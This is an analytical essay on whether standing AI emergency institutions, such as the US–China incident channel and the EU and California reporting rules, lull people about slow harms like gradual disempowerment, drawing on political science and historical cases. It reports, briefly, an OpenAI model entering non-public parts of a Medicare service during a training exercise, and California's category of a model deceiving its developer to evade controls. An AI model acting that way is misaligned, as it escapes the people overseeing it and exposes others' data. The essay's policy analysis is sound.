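# Do Standing AI Emergency Institutions Create False Reassurance About Slow Harms?

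## AI emergency institutions and the objection to them

An AI emergency institution is a standing hotline, notification rule or response body that governments create for sudden, serious AI incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into a power grid's control system, a thief copying the files of a dangerous model, or a developer losing control of a system during testing. Older fields have long had equivalents. Washington and Moscow opened their direct line in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1986, months after Chernobyl, states adopted a convention that obliges them to notify one another of nuclear accidents. The same reasoning readily applies to AI, since officials in a fast-moving crisis should already know whom to call and what to tell them.

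Governments began building emergency institutions for AI, such as hotlines, in 2025 and 2026, and some politicians want more of them. One objection is that people who hear that an AI hotline exists may conclude that somebody is managing AI risk, and may then worry less about harms that build up without any emergency, such as people's gradual loss of influence over the economy and the state. If so, even an institution that works well in an emergency could do damage the rest of the time. Judging this objection requires knowing what the institutions cover, which is less than their names suggest.

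### The US–China channel

The most prominent of these institutions is still mostly an announcement. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, September 21, 2026) reported a proposal for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a state visit two days later. When the visit ended, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a separate channel for incidents.

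*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts. The White House called the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the China–U.S. AI Dialogue and promised the exchange "in November 2026". Each government published a single sentence about the channel, saying that they had agreed to establish one for incidents. Neither sentence includes the earlier proposal's limit to national security. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), described the Chinese statement as one page long and light on details.

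Almost all the details needed to make this a working hotline were left for later. In early October 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss"), which set out what the talks would have to settle. The two sides would first need to agree on what counts as a major risk and a severe loss of control. Then they would have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen when one side fails to report. The commentary also argued that the channel would be useful beyond crisis management, because without notifications nobody builds up the record of cases needed to see how the risk is changing.

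Six weeks later, the public materials still did not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one country could misread the other's technical accident as an attack.

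It also illustrates the difficulty with an incident from June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence of access to individual patients' records. If the server had been in Shanghai, would Washington have owed Beijing a call, and how soon? Would Beijing have believed that it was an accident? Neither government has given the public a way to answer these questions.

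It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. On November 10 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, predicted that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance it. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later EconoTimes noted that the governments had announced no date. AI came up when Trump and Xi met on November 19, for about an hour according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged closer coordination against AI's safety risks, but mentions neither the channel nor any session of the dialogue. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails"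 and added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On November 24 a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The China–US AI dialogue: what to discuss next") still described the round as scheduled for that month.

The leaders talked about AI in November, and officials may or may not have held the round they promised. In mid-November, Bessent said the two countries were establishing the channel, so it can't be assumed to be operating today.

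### Reporting deadlines, emergency plans and calls for more

The European Union's rules are much more detailed. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for such models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 and which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. A company has two days from learning that its model was involved to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and ten for a death. It has fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of the laws that protect fundamental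 rights. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers stolen or altered weights and loss of control over a model, if these lead to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test built to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such deception counts even if nobody has been harmed,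 so the law covers some warning signs as well as some disasters.

The statute defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, "arising from a single incident". This excludes harm spread across many small incidents, however large the total.

China's arrangements are broader and vaguer. In February 2025 the central leadership issued a revised national emergency plan, which divides responsibilities for disasters from earthquakes to epidemics and lists AI security among the risks to prepare for. (The Chinese word covers both safety and security.) Two months later Xi told a Politburo study session that the country needed systems for AI monitoring, early warning and emergency response. This gives officials a mandate to prepare, but it doesn't give developers a timetable comparable to the European one.

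Governments may set up more AI emergency institutions. In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees commerce and technology, proposed a secure US–China line for AI emergencies, modeled on the Cold War hotline. The proposal is part of a six-point framework that would also require independent audits of advanced models before release (IANS, *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*, 2026). On December 5 Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, told the Doha Forum that Britain and China "can agree on crisis hotlines and incident reporting" (Europeans TODAY, *Why MI6's chief wants to talk to China about AI risks*, 2026). Metreweli announced no agreement or timetable. *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026) lists the dangers Metreweli singled out as potentially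 catastrophic: faster access to chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, and attacks on critical infrastructure and on the cryptography that protects the economy.

All of these would begin, or at least become visible, as an event on a specific date. The same is true of nearly everything on the European and Californian lists, because a reporting deadline has to be counted from a particular moment. The European clause on fundamental rights is a partial exception. It could cover an AI system that has been turning down one ethnic group's loan applications for years, although the deadline would still be counted only from when somebody noticed a breach of the law.

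### Harms with no triggering event

A slow harm is damage that accumulates through many small changes, with no single event that would trigger an emergency response. Antibiotic resistance is a familiar example. Each prescription is defensible, but the drugs gradually become less effective.

Gradual disempowerment is the slow AI harm with the most developed theory. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues named it in January 2025, in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They start from the observation that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. Employers needed workers, so workers could bargain. Governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and had to give them something in return. Writers, teachers and audiences decided which ideas spread. People also have formal means of influence, such as votes and purchases, but on this account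 these get much of their force from people's ability to stop the system by withdrawing.

AI weakens this dependence wherever it becomes the cheaper or better substitute. A firm that replaces its staff no longer has to keep them content. A state that draws most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies starts to resemble an oil state, whose rulers can fund the government without the population's consent. These changes also reinforce one another, because those who gain economic power can use it to shape opinion and law, and the new laws can then speed up the replacement. All this can happen without any AI system rebelling or any person intending it, through choices by managers, ministers and customers that are each sensible under competition. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in a permanent loss of human control over civilization, which they count as an existential catastrophe.

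That argument is based on incentives and historical analogies, not measurements. The largest open question is probably whether people with loyal and capable AI advisers would see the loss of influence coming and stop it. The objection to emergency institutions does not depend on the answer, because it assumes only that there are some serious slow harms that early work can reduce. A partial loss of influence, short of catastrophe, would qualify.

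An invented example shows why nobody would call an emergency hotline about a slow harm. A welfare agency buys an AI system to draft rulings on appeals from people refused disability payments. In the first year, caseworkers read every draft and change one in five. As the drafts improve, they change only one in fifty, and the agency lays off half the caseworkers. By the sixth year, the few remaining staff approve rulings in batches, and none of them could decide a hard case alone. The system makes fewer mistakes than the old office did, and claimants get their answers in a day. But claimants can no longer persuade an official who has discretion, and the minister no longer depends on a workforce that might refuse an unjust instruction or tell a newspaper about it. Parliament has also lost most of the people who knew from the inside how the scheme works.

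This case would not activate any of the institutions above. Nobody died and nobody's legal rights were breached, so there is nothing to report to Brussels. California's definition requires a single incident, and this case consists of several hundred thousand correct rulings. Washington would have nothing to tell Beijing. The same thing could happen in tax offices, courts, banks and newsrooms over the same ten years without triggering a reporting deadline.

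Failing to detect slow harms is not a defect in the hotlines, just as failing to detect damp is not a defect in a smoke alarm. For the objection to hold, people must also stop checking for slow harms because they have the hotlines.

### The objection in five steps

Spelled out, the objection is a chain:

1. By setting up an AI emergency institution, a government sends a signal, whether it means to or not, through the announcement, the institution's name and the news coverage.
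2. Some audience reads the signal as "AI risk is handled".
3. That audience becomes less concerned about AI, including about slow harms that the institution does not cover.
4. As a result people do less work on slow harms. They pass fewer laws, fund less research and put less pressure on companies.
5. The loss from the missing work is larger than the benefit that the institution brings in emergencies.

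False reassurance is greater confidence that a risk is handled than the actual protection justifies. Complacency is the reduced concern or effort that follows from reassurance. Some reassurance is justified. If the US–China channel does make Beijing less likely to mistake a runaway American agent for an attack, people should worry a little less about that. The error the objection describes is carrying that relief over to other kinds of AI risk that the channel does nothing about.

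The names make this error easy. "Super Intelligence Dialogue" sounds like a forum for the whole subject, and the governments did give it that scope, "risks and benefits", but the accompanying channel covers only incidents. The Associated Press called the channel a "new AI safety channel" in its headline, which is much broader than the "AI-related incidents" described in the article. BigGo Finance's headline reported that the two leaders had agreed on guardrails, although its article included Trump's admission that they had not defined them. Other outlets put the trust deficit or the unclear thresholds in their headlines. Readers in the autumn of 2026 could therefore find both reassuring and sceptical messages, but headlines cannot show which ones they took away.

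The objection also depends on all five of its steps holding together. If every announced institution sends some signal, and each of the other four steps has a 70 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole objection has about a 24 percent chance of holding. The 70 percent figure is arbitrary, and the steps are more matters of degree than of yes or no, since concern might fall slightly or by half. Still, the calculation shows that the conclusion can be unlikely even when each step sounds plausible on its own. It is also possible to accept only part of the objection. Someone can accept the first four steps, think the emergency benefit is larger than the loss, and conclude that governments should build the hotline and take care to describe it accurately.

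The complaints that EconoTimes collected about the US–China channel differ from the five-step objection. LaRoche worries that the countries have no common criteria for using it, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution warned that distrust could hold cooperation back. Both concerns are about whether the channel will work, and the natural remedy is to put more effort into it. Someone who makes the five-step objection could believe that the channel will work flawlessly and still oppose it.

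A simple survey experiment could test the middle steps directly. Researchers could show a random half of the sample a news story about the AI hotline and the other half a story on an unrelated subject, then ask everyone how much they worry about a sudden AI disaster and, separately, how much they worry about people slowly losing their say. If reassurance spreads as the objection claims, the hotline story should lower both worries. If the story reminds people that AI is dangerous enough to need a hotline, both should rise. The objection's logic does not rule out this alarm effect, a rise in concern caused by the existence or activity of a protective measure. A third group could read an accurate account of what the hotline does not cover, which would show whether the problem comes from the institution or from the publicity.

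Testing for a fall in actual work is harder. Comparing the months before and after September 2026 would reveal very little, because the channel was a product of rising concern. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that the agreement followed weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics. Whatever prompted those calls would keep affecting bills and budgets with or without a hotline.

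### Four audiences

The word "people" in the five steps lumps together at least four groups: the public, legislators, officials and developers. They get different signals and know different amounts, so a step may hold for some groups but not others.

Members of the public depend most on headlines and know least about thresholds and staffing, so they are the easiest to mislead about what an AI emergency institution covers. They are also the least likely to have heard of it, and an institution can't reassure people who don't know it exists. Probably very few people outside the industry could say what the European Code's five-day deadline is for, but many more would hear about a summit between two presidents. If the objection holds for the public, it should hold much more for widely publicised hotlines than for reporting rules.

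Legislators and their staff can find out what an institution covers, but a hotline might still tempt them because it is cheap, hard to oppose, and lets them show voters that they have acted. In the one example at hand, though, a senator who wanted a hotline did not treat it as a substitute for dealing with slow harms. Besides the China hotline, Cantwell's framework, as IANS reports it, contains support for workers adapting to AI, safeguards against AI simply replacing them, and a right to have a qualified person review consequential automated decisions. That right would directly address the case of the welfare agency above, although by the sixth year the agency might struggle to find a qualified person. But this is only one senator's proposal, and it is unclear which parts would survive a negotiation. If the objection is right, the hotline would.

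Officials, both ministers and civil servants, include the people who know best how unfinished these bodies are. Those who have to write the alert thresholds are unlikely to believe that AI risk is handled. Work on slow harms may still suffer without any false reassurance, since a ministry can move its few AI specialists to an incident desk while its staff remain just as worried. It is harder to tell what ministers believe. Bessent presented the channel as one part of a growing agenda, alongside model testing and keeping human judgment in command. Trump agreed to the channel in September while voicing reluctance about new guardrails, and in November, on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, declared opposition to strong regulation of AI. This looks like the objection's prediction of a hotline in place of rules, but Trump's stated reason was American leadership in the technology, not confidence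 in the hotline, so he would probably have been just as reluctant without it.

Developers have the least need of a signal from government, because they know more about their own systems than any regulator does. They receive a list of reportable events with deadlines. California's 15-day rule is unlikely to reassure a safety researcher at an AI company, but the company's lawyers and managers could more plausibly treat the list as all the company must do, and staff the work accordingly. Effort on slow harms would then fall or never start, without anyone having felt reassured about AI.

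The groups also act on one another, so the chain can begin in one group and end in another. Suppose voters take the hotline to mean that the problem is being handled and stop writing to their representatives. Even a well-informed legislator who doesn't share that belief then has less reason to devote a scarce committee hearing to the slow loss of human influence, and a developer who was expecting that hearing has less reason to prepare for it. An experiment on voters alone would detect the reassurance but miss its effect on legislators and developers, and a study of legislators' beliefs would also miss that effect because it would find them well informed.

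## Symbolic policy and the quieting of public demand

The American political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960) that governments often settle a public worry by passing a law that makes people feel protected, and that the feeling can last for decades even if the law protects hardly anyone. He expanded the theory in a 1964 book, *The Symbolic Uses of Politics*. A symbolic policy, in this sense, is an official action that mainly affects how people feel about a problem rather than the problem itself. Voters who stop writing to their representatives because they have heard about a hotline would fit this theory.

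### Edelman's argument and evidence

Political scientists in 1960 often explained one group's success by the apathy of its opponents. Edelman objected that nobody can observe apathy, which is a state of mind. An observer can see quiescence, meaning that a group makes no demands. A group may be quiescent because it doesn't care, thinks protest is futile, or is satisfied. Some groups are satisfied only by resources, such as money or the freedom to do something, while others are satisfied by signs that somebody is dealing with whatever threatens them.

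Edelman attributed the difference to organization, in passages of his 1964 book that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *A Must Read* (Econlib, 2010). Small, organized groups have precise information and pursue specific benefits, while large, unorganized publics have vague information and respond to symbols. An electricity company, for example, employs people who know what each clause of a rate schedule is worth. A household might save a few dollars a month from a better schedule, but it can't easily judge one and hears only that a public commission now supervises prices. The company gets the rates it wants, and the commission's existence reassures the household. Edelman thought the organized group could even end up with more than it would have had without the law, because the law had calmed everyone else. He also claimed that the provisions of a statute that least affect who gets what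 tend to receive the most publicity.

Edelman relied mainly on other scholars' studies of American regulation, including work on antitrust enforcement and the independent commissions, but also used his own research on radio licensing. These studies repeatedly found that regulators delivered much less to the public than their statutes promised. Edelman noted that the Federal Communications Commission stressed public service most strongly in decisions that let ownership become more concentrated.

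This is decent evidence that the laws underperformed, but much weaker evidence that they kept the public quiet. People may have ignored their electricity rates out of indifference, one of Edelman's own alternative explanations, because a few dollars a month weren't worth a protest. Edelman argued in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* (1973) that companies would certainly face massive protests if they raised their rates every year or two with no pretence of supervision. That is plausible, but Edelman did not test it, for instance by comparing places with and without a commission where prices rose equally.

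The theory can also become hard to refute if an industry's resistance and its acquiescence both count as evidence of theater. Kling applied it to the consumer finance agency that Elizabeth Warren was then setting up, and predicted that the agency would reassure the public while the banks kept collecting. A reader asked why the banks were fighting Warren if that was true. Another replied that they might only be pretending to.

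Edelman's 1973 paper limits the theory of symbolic reassurance to cases where people are anxious and a policy's effects are hard to see. Residents who want a traffic light know whether they have one. Civil rights laws reassured affluent liberals, but a Black man whom the police falsely arrested and beat knew that those laws had not protected him. This suggests that an AI emergency institution would do little to calm people who have lost a job to AI. It would be much more likely to calm people about the gradual loss of human influence, because hardly anyone can tell from daily life how far that loss has gone.

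### Symbolic policies, weak policies and first steps

A weak policy may not give anyone a false impression, though critics often call any policy that does too little "symbolic." A one-cent fuel tax would slightly reduce emissions, and few drivers would conclude that the government had solved climate change. A sincere first step may also achieve little at the start, but it builds something that later policy can use, such as an agency with trained staff or a habit of sharing data. Officials' motives don't determine whether a policy is symbolic, since Edelman thought that the most powerful symbols come from officials who believe in them.

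A policy can also be real for one AI risk and symbolic for another. The US–China channel for AI incidents could turn out to be a weak policy against emergencies, or a first step towards a strong one. In either case it does nothing about slow harms, so any reassurance it provides about them is purely symbolic.

### The public as a thermostat

Edelman offered no way to measure how much demand a symbol removes. A model by Christopher Wlezien, another political scientist, helps with this, although Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, was asking whether voters notice what governments do. If they do, they should ask for less once the government provides more, as a thermostat stops calling for heat when the room warms up. In symbols:

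R = P* − P

P* is the level of policy the public prefers, P is the current level, and R is how much more the public wants. Wlezien measured P by the money Congress had appropriated. But voters can react only to the level they believe exists, so for a symbolic policy P has to be the perceived level.

Suppose the public wants protection against slow AI harms to be at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. The actual level is 20 and everybody knows it, so demand for more protection is 40. The government then opens an AI hotline, which does nothing about slow harms, but voters mistake it for general protection and now put the level at 35. Demand drops to 25, while the real shortfall is still 40. If legislators keep adding protection until voters stop asking, and voters judge each addition correctly, they will stop when the perceived level reaches 60. The actual level will then be 45, and it will stay there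 until voters discover their mistake.

The hotline might also convince people that AI is more dangerous than they had thought. If it raised the level of protection they want from 60 to 80, demand would be 80 − 35 = 45, higher than before the hotline existed. A symbolic act lowers demand only when it raises perceived protection by more than it raises the protection people want.

Wlezien tested the model on American opinion about federal spending. Since 1973, the General Social Survey had asked people whether the government was spending too little, too much or about the right amount in various areas. Wlezien subtracted the "too much" share from the "too little" share to get net support for more spending, then compared yearly changes in net support with changes in appropriations from 1977 to 1991. For defense, Wlezien also adjusted for how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union, as a stand-in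 for how much defense they wanted. A one percent rise in real defense appropriations lowered net support for more defense spending by 2.7 percentage points. There were only fifteen yearly observations, but the result held when Wlezien left out 1981 and 1982, the years of the largest increases.

The public reacted to appropriations, which are decisions, and showed no separate reaction to the spending that followed. So people can feel that a need has been met before anything has changed. But Congress generally spends what it appropriates, so the data are little help in predicting how people would react to a decision that was never carried out, or how long they would stay calm. People also showed no separate reaction to budget requests, which suggests that a proposal alone is not enough to satisfy them. Wlezien took the results as a sign that the public is fairly well informed, which is close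 to the opposite of Edelman's view.

The results for social programs bear more directly on whether reassurance spreads from one AI risk to another. Among cities, education, the environment, health and welfare, only support for welfare spending responded reliably to the category's own appropriations. But support for more spending fell in all five categories when total social appropriations rose. People seem to have treated the programs as a group, so more money for health could reduce demand for more money for schools. However, a ten percent rise in total social appropriations lowered net support by only about 1.8 points, compared with 27 points for a similar rise in defense.

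Support for defense and social spending, by contrast, moved in opposite directions. When fear of the Soviet Union made Americans want more defense, their support for social spending fell, and it recovered when the fear eased. If the public treats AI emergencies and slow AI harms like health and education, a hotline could lower demand for action on both. If it treats them like defense and social spending, calming people about emergencies could make them more willing to spend on addressing slow harms. Much of the objection depends on which comparison is closer, and nobody appears to have measured that.

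Wlezien found no reliable public response to policy on crime, foreign aid or space exploration, and suggested that people take in little information about policy in those areas. The Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022) describes later work in which Wlezien and Stuart Soroka found that television and newspaper coverage gives a good signal of the direction of national policy, and that the whole public responds to it, including the less informed. These findings fit the expectation that a widely publicised hotline would reassure more people than a reporting rule.

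In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner restrict the thermostatic model further, to issues that divide the parties. Opinion on cultural change follows long trends as values shift, whatever the government does. AI doesn't yet fit neatly into either group. If attitudes to AI follow a long trend of their own, a hotline may barely affect them.

### What happened after 1963

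The best historical test is probably 1963, because Washington and Moscow agreed that year on both their hotline and the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The Senate approved it on September 24, and American concern about nuclear weapons then collapsed. In *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Paul Boyer (1984) reports that 64 percent of Americans in 1959 named war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem. Only 16 percent did in 1965, and the issue soon vanished from the list. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, attracted twenty-five in the spring of 1964 and disbanded.

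Meanwhile the arms race continued. Boyer notes that the United States conducted more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it, and that some of the devices were fifty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. That comparison is a little unfair to the treaty, since a moratorium had stopped American testing for nearly three of the earlier five years, but the treaty clearly didn't stop weapons development. The arms-control specialist Bernard Feld later called it an ecological blessing and "an arms-control disaster".

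The treaty also had a practical effect. Radioactive strontium had been turning up in wheat and milk, and in late 1959, 77 percent of Americans wanted the temporary halt to testing to continue. The treaty ended the American and Soviet tests that were spreading fallout, so the people who had been protesting about fallout had good reason to stop. Boyer also concedes that people had some rational basis for fearing war less, because relations with Moscow had improved. The false part of the reassurance was the belief that the treaty had begun to end the arms race.

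There is direct evidence that some activists believed something like this. Students for a Democratic Society, soon to be the leading organization of the student left, cited the test ban in a 1963 manifesto as a sign that the Kennedy administration understood the need to avoid nuclear war, and concluded that it could concentrate on other things. In January 1964 Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, listed the treaty, the end of the Cuban crisis and signs of better relations among the reasons public attention had moved on. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* likewise describes activists who were persuaded by the treaty and détente that the danger was over, but also others who were simply exhausted.

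Boyer treats the perception of lower risk as one cause among five. Underground tests produced no mushroom clouds for television, so the danger felt less immediate. Enthusiasm for nuclear power gave the atom a friendlier image. Strategy became a specialist subject, and under its central doctrine, deterrence, the weapons existed to prevent their own use. Then Vietnam dominated the news and the protest movement. In a 1969 Gallup poll that asked for the country's two or three most important problems, 63 percent mentioned Vietnam and 2 percent mentioned nuclear war.

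The polling can't separate these causes because the two readings, 64 and 16 percent, were taken six years apart, and the Cuban missile crisis, the treaty and the first major escalation in Vietnam all happened between them. The readings also measure how urgent people found the issue compared with others, not demand in Wlezien's sense. Someone who named Vietnam in 1969 could still have wanted much stricter limits on nuclear weapons.

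There is no good reason to credit or blame the hotline for easing Americans' fear of nuclear war. Boyer's article looks for anything that might have made Americans complacent but doesn't mention the hotline. This doesn't prove that the hotline had no effect, but the omission would be strange if the hotline had been an important source of comfort. Americans also came to fear nuclear war again in the early 1980s, while the hotline was still in service.

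The treaty is a better warning for AI policy than the hotline, but it differs from an AI emergency institution in an important way. The treaty removed the most visible sign of the danger, while an AI hotline leaves chatbots, data centers and layoffs in public view.

### Demand for AI regulation around September 2026

So far, American polls show no sign of a similar fall. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the most useful series, because it repeats the same questions. When people were asked to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, the share who included AI rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in early October. Washington and Beijing announced their channel on September 26, between the last two polls. The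 share rose by five points between those polls, as it had between August and September.

Navigator Research also found that 66 percent wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December. That share is the closest available equivalent to Wlezien's R. AI policy grew over the same period, with California's reporting law taking effect in January. If people answer questions about AI regulation the way they answer questions about defense, the protection they wanted must have grown faster than the protection they thought they had.

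These figures make a large, immediate drop in concern unlikely, but they can't rule out a smaller one. For example, perhaps 25 percent would have put AI in their top five without the channel. The October poll also came very early. Rabinowitch noticed the change of mood more than three months after the Senate's vote on the test ban, and the equivalent date for the AI channel is January 2027.

Other polls from those weeks add little on this point, because each used different questions. Just before the announcement, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published four days after the announcement, found that 73 percent were concerned about a possible threat to human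 survival. Comparing the two would mostly measure the difference in wording. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults interviewed between September 24 and 28, both before and after the announcement. It found that 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly, but it doesn't compare the responses from before the announcement with those from after it.

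It is harder to distinguish concern about emergencies from concern about slow harms. In Labow's survey, about eight in ten people wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, which could mean stopping a runaway system next year or keeping officials in charge of benefit decisions for the next thirty years. Navigator Research came closer to separating these concerns by asking people to choose their top two from a list. Of those asked, 44 percent chose safety and security, including cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, and 35 percent chose effects on society, including dependence on AI and students failing to develop skills.

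Repeating that question would not be enough to detect false reassurance. Respondents have only two choices, so if a hotline made them less worried about cyberattacks, some would pick dependence on AI instead, and concern about slow harms would appear to rise even if nobody worried about them more. Navigator Research also asked about each concern separately and found a majority worried about every one. Repeating those questions could show whether worry about dependence falls along with worry about attacks, particularly if the pollsters also asked who had heard of the hotline.

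## Security theater and untested plans

A poll can measure whether a hotline has calmed people, but not whether their calm is justified. The security technologist Bruce Schneier argues in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* (2008) that people can feel secure when they are in danger, or the reverse, and that they mostly act on the feeling.

### Feeling safe and being safe

Being safe and feeling safe can combine in four ways. A nervous airline passenger is safe but feels unsafe. The same person may feel safe driving, which is more dangerous. Schneier (2008), in *The Psychology of Security (Part 1)*, noted that cars killed about 40,000 people a year in the United States alone, while planes killed only hundreds worldwide. In the other two cases, the feeling is accurate. A rabbit grazing in an empty field is safe and calm, and one that has just seen a fox is in danger and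 frightened.

Security theater is Bruce Schneier's term for visible measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. *Beyond Security Theater*, on his site Schneier on Security, gives the example of office guards who check that every visitor has a photo ID, although nobody has explained what that prevents. Another example is the National Guard troops at American airports after September 11, 2001, whose guns had no bullets.

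Schneier (2007) also defends some security theater. *In Praise of Security Theater* describes a maternity ward where every baby wore an electronic ankle bracelet that set off an alarm at the door. Kidnappers had taken about 233 American babies in 22 years, roughly one in every 375,000 born, while one in 145 died in infancy. The bracelets could hardly reduce such a small risk, but they let mothers relax while doctors took the babies away for tests. The mothers had been more frightened than the facts justified, so the bracelets brought their fear closer to the actual risk. Schneier says the same of tamper-resistant packaging, which drug makers introduced in the 1980s after some highly publicized poisonings. A syringe can pierce the seal, but the packaging eased a widespread fear of a tiny risk. Schneier treats these cases as exceptions and thinks politicians and companies usually use theater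 to avoid the harder work of making people safe.

This defense applies only when people are more afraid than they should be. According to Schneier's summary of research on risk perception, people tend to exaggerate sudden and immediate dangers and play down diffuse or slowly evolving ones. If AI follows this pattern, a hotline might usefully calm an exaggerated fear of runaway agents. But people would already be too relaxed about gradually losing influence, and reassuring them about that would make their beliefs less accurate. The equivalent mistake in the maternity ward would be for a mother to stop watching for a fever because her baby had a bracelet, though Schneier doesn't report any mother doing that. The pattern is only a general tendency, and many experts would deny that the public exaggerates the danger of an AI emergency.

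Schneier thinks people's sense of security comes to match their actual security when they have enough examples to judge by and aren't too emotional about them. Buyers of burglar alarms, for example, can look at the crime rate. But if a country had no terrorist attacks before it built a counterterrorism system and has none afterwards, nobody can tell whether the system works. An AI hotline will be hard to judge for the same reason as long as serious incidents between the two countries remain rare.

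### The Alaskan oil-spill plans

Emergency plans can be theater too. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Clarke calls some of them "fantasy documents", plans that have no chance of working but symbolize control to the public and to the organizations that write them. Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, retells how the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war specified who would take over as managers died, and how members of Congress asked who would be left to write letters.

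Clarke had studied a more serious case ten years earlier. On March 24, 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of crude oil. For *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (1989), Clarke interviewed about twenty people from the organizations involved and examined the emergency plan of Alyeska, the consortium of seven oil companies that ran the Alaskan pipeline. Alyeska had promised to lead the immediate response to any spill in the Sound.

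Alyeska's plan ran to 248 pages, about two-thirds of them maps and lists of equipment. State regulators had insisted, over Alyeska's strong objections, that it include a scenario for a large spill. Alyeska supplied about two pages of detail and opened them by saying that such a spill was highly unlikely. The scenario resembled the real accident in size but in little else, judging by Clarke's account and the official report to the president, *The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (Skinner and Reilly, 1989).

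| | Alyeska's scenario | March 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil spilled | 200,000 barrels | About 260,000 barrels |
| Weather | Light wind and low seas | Calm at first, then 70 mph winds by the third day |
| First equipment at the ship | Within 5 hours | After more than 10 hours |
| Chemicals to disperse the oil | On site, probably within 17 hours | 4,000 gallons on hand, nearly 500,000 needed |
| Coordination | No confusion between agencies | Several plans with no common chain of command |

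Alyeska expected to recover half the oil at sea and leave only 5 percent in the environment. On the night of the accident, its one barge for carrying booms, the floating barriers that contain a slick, was due for replacement, and crews had unloaded its 7,000 feet of boom. By the time they had reloaded it and reached the ship, more than 10 million gallons were in the water. Clarke doubts that a faster response would have made much difference, because the slick was too big for any boom then available, so the plan counts as a fantasy and not just a good plan carried out badly.

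It is harder to show that the plan made anyone careless. Skinner and Reilly thought the various plans "arguably served to reinforce a dangerous complacency". Clarke heard the word "complacent" repeatedly in interviews. On learning of the accident, Coast Guard vice admiral Clyde Robbins first thought it was impossible, because "we have the perfect system". Alyeska had once employed a team dedicated to spill preparation and response, but in the early 1980s it gave its response team other main duties. The head of the state's environmental agency admitted that regulators had trusted the industry too much.

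These are good signs of complacency, but the complacency has other explanations. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission (1990) blamed years of success, noting that tankers had crossed the Sound safely more than 8,700 times before the *Exxon Valdez* sailed. That record was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. Studies for the commission put the rate of such disasters at about one in 11,600 trips, and at that rate a run of 8,700 safe trips would happen almost half the time. The commission also blamed self-regulation and the pressure to save time. Tankers were supposed to slow for ice. According to the commission's chairman, that rule held for two years, until the oil industry went to court to stop the state from enforcing it. Shippers then ignored it and the Coast Guard let them.

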